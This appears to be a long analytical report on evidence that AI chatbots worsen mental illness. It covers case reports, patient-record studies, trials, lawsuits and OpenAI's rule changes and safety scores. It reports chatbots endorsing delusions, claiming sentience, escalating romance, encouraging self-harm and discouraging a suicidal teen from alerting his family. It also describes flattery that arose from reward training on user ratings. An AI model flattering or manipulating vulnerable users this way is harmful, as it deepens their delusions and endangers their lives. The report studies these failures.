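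The case of a 48-year-old man comes closest to testing whether a chatbot caused the harm. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom often stop the drug, see whether the patient improves, and watch for the symptom's return if the patient takes the drug again. This man was hospitalized with delusions that a lawsuit blames on ChatGPT, then started using it again and died. But he also stopped his therapy, which could explain the relapse just as well.

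OpenAI also called these cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the details. It addressed cause more fully in the separate case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, arguing that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. Even if that is true, it would not rule out harm, because someone with a long-standing illness can still die because of what happened in their final week.

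More cases of the same kind would not settle whether chatbots harm vulnerable users. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 people whose conversations with chatbots led them to outlandish beliefs, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). More than 60% of the group's members reportedly had no history of mental illness. This is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill, because everyone who develops psychosis has no history of it before their first episode. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, there would be 200,000 new cases a year among 800 million weekly users even if chatbots had no effect.

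Psychiatrists are more careful about timing in their case reports. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He had already begun treatment for psychosis when he started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, so the chatbot cannot have started his illness, though it may have hindered his recovery. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British case in which drugs had triggered a man's mania. The chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. In both cases, the chatbot more plausibly harmed someone who was already unwell than caused the illness.

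### What patient records show

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

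The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but that figure does not measure the rate of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they would have missed many cases. Østergaard told Aarhus University, in *New research*, that his group was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". A note that mentions ChatGPT also does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the patient's illness. Delusions have long involved the technology of their day, and a patient who is paranoid about a chatbot today might have been paranoid about the radio a century ago. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic account from 1919 of patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the bed.

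Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to separate these possibilities. *JAMA Psychiatry* published their results in October 2026. They searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. As *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* explains, two researchers then sorted the patients into three groups:

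- People who used AI in a neutral way, for example to look for recipes
- People whose delusions involved AI but who had no recorded chatbot use
- People whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, which the researchers called "AI psychosis"

They further divided the last group by the role the chatbot seemed to play: a catalyst that brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author of a harmful story, or the object of the delusion.

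*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that AI psychosis was rare among the 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at the centre. Of the cases the researchers found, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*).

That percentage suggests that a history of psychosis is a poor guide to who is at risk. It does not show that chatbots set off those first episodes. People usually develop psychosis when young, and young people use chatbots more. Clinicians also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for years, so they are more likely to hear about chatbot use. In addition, patients were counted in this category only if a researcher reading their notes had concluded that the chatbot made things worse. The study can describe these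 patients, but their number cannot prove that the conclusion was right.

### Surveys and real conversations

Patient records leave out anyone who never sees a psychiatrist. Surveys can include these people, but they usually measure AI use and symptoms at the same time, so they usually can't show which came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 32% of daily AI users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms. The link held for personal use but not for work or school use.

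Such a gap could arise even if chatbots did no harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others are depressed, however much they use chatbots. Suppose also that 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users. Of the 130 heavy users, 21 are depressed, or 16%. Of the 870 light users, 99 are depressed, or 11%. Heavy users are over 40% more likely to be depressed, but only because lonely people are more likely both to be depressed and to use chatbots heavily.

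Perlis and colleagues accept that depression may lead people to use AI, rather than AI use leading to depression. Their figures give another reason to doubt that AI use causes depressive symptoms. If it did, heavier users would probably have had more symptoms. But compared with people who never used AI, once-a-day users scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

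A similar caution applies to *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students. It found no clear link between how often students used AI and depressive symptoms. Using AI for companionship had a slight link with symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but the links for programming (0.057) and help with writing (0.060) were slightly larger. Asking a chatbot to fix code seems unlikely to cause depression, and students who are struggling with their courses may ask for more help.

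Companies can study users' conversations directly. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. They found severe examples in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

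These rates are low, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could still have many such conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a conversation what the user did next. They did find some people who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person over the several weeks that a delusion may take to develop.

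In OpenAI's analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed the emotional signs the classifiers looked for. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. A study could find almost no effect on the average user and still miss serious harm to this group.

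### Why a million users proves neither harm nor safety

OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Critics cite the figure as a sign that the product is dangerous, and defenders cite it as a sign that people in distress have chosen the product because it is useful, but the figure alone supports neither view.

Suppose exactly 1 million of 800 million weekly users, or 0.125%, show such signs. To judge the chatbot's effect, we would need to know how many would have shown them without it. The best estimate would come from similar people who do not use a chatbot, and the table gives three possibilities for that group.

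| Share of similar non-users with the same signs | Number expected among 800 million people | Difference among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100% | 800,000 | 200,000 more than expected |
| 0.125% | 1,000,000 | None |
| 0.150% | 1,200,000 | 200,000 fewer than expected |

The same figure of one million users could therefore be consistent with net harm, no net effect or net benefit. Even no net effect, as in the middle row, would not prove that the chatbot was safe, because it might have harmed 100,000 people and helped another 100,000.

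Nobody has a good comparison group of non-users. OpenAI detects distress from what people type in private, and there is no equivalent record for non-users. A survey could ask both groups the same questions, but distress may lead people to start using a chatbot, so users could look worse off from the start. Randomly assigning what each person uses would avoid this problem.

### What experiments have found

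Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

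The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

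The random assignment does allow comparisons between the groups, and these partly contradict the idea that a warmer chatbot is more harmful. At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The engaging voice had the largest advantage on dependence. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. All of these differences were small, and those for loneliness were between 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

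The adjusted figures compare people with the same amount of daily use, which could make the engaging voice's effect look more favourable than it is. People with that voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed, and people who spent longer had worse results. If the voice encourages people to talk for longer, holding time constant removes part of its effect.

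Press coverage of the trial often focused on the finding that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This was true in every group, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly might have talked more. The finding is therefore a correlation, like those from the surveys, although the researchers improved on the surveys by accounting for how lonely people were at the start.

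Another weakness is that about 61% of the 2,539 people Phang and colleagues report recruiting did not complete the trial. The 981 who remained would give a distorted picture if people who were becoming dependent stayed because they enjoyed the chatbot, or if distressed people dropped out.

A newer British study is larger and tests the chatbot's personality more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 89% completed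 the trial. Another 1,506 people used the model only once.

People who used the relationship-seeking versions became more attached. When conversations ended, they were about six points sadder on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder versions, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded, as their lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to four by the twentieth session.

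Kirk and colleagues found that some users' questionnaire answers showed them wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, the figure was one in 11. These answers are not a diagnosis, but because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's personality, they are good evidence that a developer's design choices can cause attachment.

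People became most attached to the moderately warm version and less attached to the most effusive one. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. This supports critics who worry more about a chatbot that acts like a friend than about one that writes erotica.

Despite the increase in attachment, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up marginally worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse than those who had used the model once, so the emotional conversations may simply not have helped, rather than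 done harm.

Two smaller trials included people who did not use a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one that assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. The other trial lasted three weeks, and *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports that depressive symptoms fell among ChatGPT users compared with people who received nothing.

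Together, the trials make it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does much harm to the average adult within a month. They provide very little evidence about rare, severe reactions. If a chatbot caused such a reaction in one person in every 1,000, a trial of 2,028 people would include about two cases, spread over five versions of the model, which is too few for a statistical test to detect. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 800,000 people.

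### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

Trials of this size cannot detect rare reactions, so much of the case that chatbots worsen delusions depends on whether the proposed mechanism works. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a person's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods. Other researchers have examined parts of this process separately.

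People normally treat someone else's agreement as evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a mathematical model to show that this can mislead even an "ideal Bayesian", meaning someone who revises beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. Suppose Martin thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. Each time it agrees, the odds double from their starting point of 1 to 9. After five agreements they are 32 to 9, or 78%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, or 99%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and his confidence should still be 10%.

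Martin's reasoning is sound apart from one mistaken assumption about the chatbot. Even a strictly accurate chatbot might not protect him, because it could mention only the true facts that suited his theory.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI. A popular chatbot's ordinary replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer. The experiment shows that agreement can cause misplaced confidence in people who are not ill, although solving a puzzle is very different from believing that one is being poisoned.

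**Escalation.** Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in return within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations lasted about twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

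The chatbot responded inconsistently to suicidal and violent thoughts. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56% of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. It also sometimes encouraged violent thoughts, though Moore and colleagues report the share as 17% in one place and a third in another.

The 19 people had volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. These percentages therefore describe conversations that went badly and can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. A follow-up using such logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), examined who was influencing whom. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the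 logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is consistent with the chatbot helping to drive the delusion, although both sides could also have been responding to something outside the conversation.

*DelusionEval* tested current chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still show some of the same behaviour as earlier models.

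**Isolation.** A friend who hears a strange theory will usually question it, change the subject or ring a relative. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot loses those checks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and lists lost sleep and withdrawal from other people among the possible early signs. The 19-year-old in the case report became more secretive as his evenings with the chatbot grew longer. But withdrawal is also an early symptom of psychosis, so it could be a cause of the illness, a result of it, or both. The trials provide little evidence on this question, because a few minutes of use a day is too little to replace time with friends.

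The way companies train chatbots may reinforce the first two steps. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. A company that trains its model to win approval could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to agree with someone who is losing touch with reality.

### Starting an illness or making it worse

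The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental-health problems. It mainly warns that people who already have such problems may use chatbots more heavily, which could make their symptoms worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis.

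Both readings fairly describe what researchers have proved, but the evidence that chatbots worsen mental illness is stronger than the evidence that they start it. The case reports, the Danish records and the proposed mechanism all suggest worsening. A psychiatrist would not advise a patient's family to agree with every delusion just because no trial had shown that doing so was harmful. Østergaard stresses that his own study does not prove cause, but he still thinks doctors know enough to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious.

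Researchers could get better evidence by offering some patients with psychosis a less agreeable chatbot, or help in using chatbots less, and seeing whether they recover faster than other patients. No ethics committee would allow the opposite experiment, in which patients get a chatbot designed to flatter their delusions. OpenAI already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different groups of users, and it could check whether signs of mania or delusion later become more common in one group than in another.

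How well targeted safeguards can work depends partly on whether the users harmed by chatbots already have a mental illness. A company might identify many people with an existing illness from what they say about diagnoses or medication, but someone heading for a first episode would have none to mention.

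## What happened when the rules changed

OpenAI has rewritten its rules and replaced its models several times since 2022, so outsiders can compare what happened with ChatGPT before and after a change. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed at the same time, but something else nearly always did, because OpenAI often revises its rules, models and product within weeks of one another.

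### The self-harm rules, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's training guidelines called for refusing requests about self-harm. Ostrovsky (2025) quotes the instruction in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*: "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'"

The first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, had a fixed rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Developers and users could override its default guidance on mental-health conversations, in which OpenAI asked the assistant to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable. The assistant "should not change or quit the conversation".

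OpenAI revised the document heavily on 12 February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. The new text (OpenAI, 2025) divided disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive material. It did not name self-harm in any of these groups, but covered it in a later section on risky situations. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm kept the same wording and had platform-level authority, the highest in the document. OpenAI made the advice on mental-health conversations, which had user-level authority, slightly firmer by telling the assistant to "never change or quit the conversation".

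Leaving self-harm off the list mattered less than it might seem. The prohibited group contained only sexual content involving minors. The main rule against helping with violent crime was in the same part as the one on self-harm, and nobody would conclude that OpenAI had begun to allow such help. The restricted group also covered detailed steps for activities that "could harm people", which on an ordinary reading includes self-harm. OpenAI gave a list of suicide methods as an example of a reply that would break the rules.

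The February 2025 text was stricter about material that a user supplied. In 2024 OpenAI had told the model never to refuse to translate, summarise or analyse such material, whatever the other rules said. In the 2025 version, this exception no longer overrode the rule on self-harm. The new text may have been looser in another way, because OpenAI ruled out exceptions for context when it defined restricted content but did not explicitly rule them out for self-harm.

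The earlier change, from refusing these conversations to continuing them, was the larger one. Under the 2022 instruction, the chatbot might have answered Martin's remark about having no reason to stick around with a one-line refusal, leaving him alone with the thought. Under the 2024 guidance, it would keep talking to him. That is safer than refusing if the chatbot asks who could be with him tonight, but more dangerous if it spends the next three hours agreeing that nobody would miss him.

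### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and in October they amended the complaint to allege that the company had deliberately removed protections to keep people talking. Ostrovsky reports that the amendment changed the family's allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

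In *News Alert* (2025), the family's lawyers make the new claim that OpenAI dismantled its suicide-prevention safeguards twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. They say Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the second change. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language | Chats per day with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|---|
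| January | A few dozen | 1.6% | About one or fewer |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April, until his death | 300 | 17% | 51 |

The share rose about tenfold. Adam was also using ChatGPT much more, so the daily number rose far more than tenfold, which makes the record more alarming than the lawyers' headline figure.

The lawyers' figures do not show that the February revision caused the rise. They give no figure for February, so the rise could have begun before or after February 12. The original complaint also alleges that in January ChatGPT started giving Adam information about suicide methods. If so, the worst failure began before OpenAI changed the text.

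The lawyers also describe that text inaccurately. It kept OpenAI's ban on encouraging self-harm and had a separate rule on imminent harm. The lawyers say OpenAI downgraded the ban to a duty to take care and prevent imminent harm, and that this allowed ChatGPT to discuss methods.

The lawyers' claim about May 2024 is stronger, because the written instruction did reverse. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o five days later, and the lawyers also say it cut months of safety testing to a week to beat Google. The effect of the new rule is therefore hard to separate from the effects of a new model and hurried testing. The date of the rule is also a poor guide to when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI said in the Model Spec that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidance already used in training. And if OpenAI had been training its models to reply supportively since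 early 2023, as it says, flat refusal had ended more than a year before the Model Spec appeared.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the 2024 rules contradicted each other, since ChatGPT had to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," he said. The written rules didn't conflict, because the ban outranked the advice to stay in the conversation, and a person can keep talking to someone without helping them to die. Edelson's objection is stronger when applied to training. A language model learns tendencies from examples rather than looking up which rule ranks higher, so if the tendency to be agreeable and keep going is stronger than the tendency to resist, the written order of the rules may make little difference.

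In one exchange quoted in the lawsuit, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room for his family to find. ChatGPT urged him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you". Under every version of the Model Spec then published, the assistant was supposed to encourage people in his position to seek support. This reply steered him away from it, so whatever the cause, the model was failing to follow OpenAI's written rules.

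OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and argued that he had found information about suicide on a website and another AI service, had misled ChatGPT about why he was asking, and had said that people he turned to ignored him. It also said that using ChatGPT for self-harm violated its terms of use.

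The 100 referrals are relevant, but they should be compared with how often Adam's chats contained self-harm language, which was about 100 times every two days at the rate the lawyers give for April. Repeated referrals also do not make up for a reply that discouraged him from letting his family know. Whatever their legal value, the terms of use are a weak defence of the safeguards, because safeguards for suicidal users exist for exactly the people who break those terms.

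Some rival explanations do not involve OpenAI's content rules. Adam had become more isolated after losing his place on the school basketball team and switching to online schooling because of a worsening illness. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can degrade over long conversations, and Adam's were very long. The original complaint alleges that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted. If so, having a person review the flags would have helped him more than a stricter Model Spec.

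According to Ostrovsky, Altman has framed deaths among ChatGPT's users as cases in which it failed to save someone. The Raines say it helped kill their son. One case is not enough to tell which view is right. OpenAI could learn more by comparing ChatGPT's replies to many suicidal users in the weeks before and after each rule change, or by training two copies of one model on the different rules and giving both the same conversations.

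### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with people and praise them far more readily. It began withdrawing the update within days. The update had changed the model's personality, with no important change to the subjects it was permitted to discuss. Nobody had written a rule in favour of flattery, and OpenAI's Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do.

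During training, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and learns to produce answers that receive higher rewards. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Martin asks whether the end of his marriage was entirely his wife's fault. A candid answer gets 8 points from the main reward and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If ratings count for a quarter of their value, the candid answer scores higher, 9.25 to 8.25. If they count for three-quarters, the flattering answer scores higher, 12.75 to 11.75. Giving more weight to what users like can therefore reward flattery even when nobody has told the model to flatter.

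Engagement also influenced the decision to release the update. According to the New York Times, OpenAI gave more weight to return visits in its A/B tests than to a warning from its own tone team. Return visits don't show whether a customer is satisfied or dependent. If Martin comes back every night because the chatbot agrees that his colleagues are plotting against him, his visits raise the count. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against that count.

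This episode offers an unusually clear before-and-after comparison of the model's behaviour, because the change took place over a few days and users noticed it at once. But along with the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and it thought these changes might have had a larger effect together than separately. The episode also provides little evidence of how many people were harmed, because nobody has published a count of crises during those days compared with the days before and after.

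Withdrawing the update didn't remove the wider problem either. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the lawsuits filed in November 2025 include one over a death that August, after the rollback. Experiments in which researchers make a model warmer can better isolate the effect of personality.

### What OpenAI loosened after October 2025

The October 2025 scores for GPT-5 predate Altman's announcement, so they cannot show what loosening did. Nor can any later score show the effect of erotica for verified adults, because OpenAI shelved it. Several smaller changes did reach users:

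- **November 2025.** GPT-5.1 Instant replaced GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI called it "more conversational", in line with Altman's promise of a friendlier ChatGPT.
- **December 2025.** GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI treated this as a fault and added safeguards around the model to counter it.
- **March 2026.** GPT-5.3 Instant came with fewer caveats and conversational dead ends, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026). VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations* reported that it also refused much less often but did not support adult content.
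- **September 2026.** GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer judgmental remarks, by OpenAI's own measurements.

The table gives scores from OpenAI's later system cards. As in the October tests, each score is the share of replies to hard cases that did not break the company's policies.

| Model | Mental health, fixed | Emotional reliance, fixed | Mental health, simulated | Emotional reliance, simulated | Self-harm | Sexual content |
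|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.836 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.884 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | Similar to 5.3 | Similar to 5.3 | 0.878 | 0.806 |
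| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | No worse than GPT-5.6 Sol | No worse than GPT-5.6 Sol |

Numbers can be compared only within a column. The two "fixed" columns show tests in which OpenAI grades the last reply in a prepared conversation. Their scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which appear to use the same tests because they give identical scores for GPT-5.1. The "simulated" columns come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and show tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes and every reply counts toward the score. The last two columns come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for which OpenAI tested four models on the same conversations.

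Inferring a trend across models from the score in each model's own card would be misleading, because the same model's score can differ between cards. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.925 on self-harm in the December card, 0.874 in March and 0.836 in May. OpenAI warns that it may test later versions of a model and that results vary, but a reader who missed the warning could mistake these scores for a steady decline in safety.

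The October results reported that GPT-5's score on self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between versions, but both versions scored 0.893 when retested for the November card. The retest still found an improvement on self-harm instructions and much larger gains on mental health and emotional reliance.

### Reading the scores

GPT-5.1 is the closest thing to a test of the friendlier personality. On the fixed tests, policy-breaking replies rose from 5.6% to 11.7% for mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance. These increases were modest compared with October's improvements, but they were in the direction critics had predicted. OpenAI had also changed how the model followed instructions and when it stopped to reason, so the friendlier tone may not have caused them.

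Trials with real users did not settle the question. OpenAI found that performance improved slightly on mental health and declined on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Such changes are hard to detect because bad replies to people in distress are rare. In a one-week trial with a million users, about 1,500 might show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in 100 of them got a bad reply, that would be 15 cases. A new model that was a third worse would produce 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

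Failures on mental health then fell to 0.5% with GPT-5.2, while emotional reliance stayed about the same. So the lower mental-health score was not a lasting effect of making the model more conversational.

The same release exposed a weakness in the tests. OpenAI's internal checks found that GPT-5.2 Instant was refusing fewer requests for sexual text, yet its score for sexual content was slightly higher than its predecessor's. A test made up of hard cases can miss a change in how a model handles ordinary requests, and the distress scores could miss a similar change.

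After that, the share of replies with prohibited sexual material rose from 6% for GPT-5.2 to 14% for GPT-5.3 and 19% for GPT-5.5. If looser limits on sexual content weakened every other safeguard, the other scores should have fallen too, but only some did. The failure rate on self-harm rose from 6% for GPT-5.2 to 12% for GPT-5.3, then hardly changed. The emotional-reliance score improved between those two models, from 0.952 to 0.992. With so few models, this is weak evidence against a general link, and it doesn't rule out a narrower link between sexual content and self-harm.

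GPT-5.3 deserves the closest attention because OpenAI deliberately made it less cautious in tone, and its self-harm score dropped in the same release. On a separate benchmark of health conversations, it also scored about 10 points lower than GPT-5.2 on the part of emergency triage that covers when to ask for more context before referring someone, though it got better at asking for missing information in general. Training it to drop unnecessary caveats may have removed some necessary ones. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in trials with real users, and said it would investigate why those results differed from the self-harm score.

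These scores describe the model alone. ChatGPT has an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotica before it reaches users, so they should see less of it than the table implies. The safeguard resembles the targeted protection Altman proposed, but OpenAI was using it to enforce its existing ban.

Results can depend as much on which model answers as on when OpenAI released it. In the November card, GPT-5's reasoning model did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on self-harm but far worse on mental health, scoring 0.466 against 0.944. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would send people in acute distress to reasoning models. On these figures, this routing would have helped someone asking about self-harm and might have harmed someone with delusions. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.915 on mental health, largely closing the gap.

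OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra's scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data have all changed. It reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation, and improved significantly in conversations where signs of self-harm emerge only from the wider context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a "Pareto improvement", meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones. If outside tests confirm this, it would be evidence that a model can refuse less without becoming less safe. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists later cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

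OpenAI was also tightening other rules throughout this period. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* set out principles for users under 18, with extra care over self-harm, romantic role-play and disordered eating. In spring 2026, OpenAI retrained its models to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation, and it built stricter treatment of teenagers into Astra's training. A later model's good score on self-harm may therefore be due to the new protections, and the score might have been higher, or no different, without the looser tone.

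## Whether training for looser content weakens safeguards

Each OpenAI release changed several things at once, so the company's published scores cannot show whether looser rules on one subject weaken protection on another. Controlled experiments, which compare a model before and after a single kind of training, provide better evidence. Nobody appears to have published one testing whether training on erotica weakens protection for suicidal users, but researchers have run similar experiments on warmth, role-play and several kinds of harmful material.

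### How one change can spread

A language model uses the same set of numbers, called weights, to write a love scene and to answer someone who wants to die. Training adjusts these weights to make the replies the developer wants more likely. The developer chooses the training examples but has no control over which other behaviours depend on the same weights.

A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". None of the requests concerned suicide or self-harm. Yet in the two small models that most often refused to engage with suicidal people, this direction also predicted which of their messages the model would refuse.

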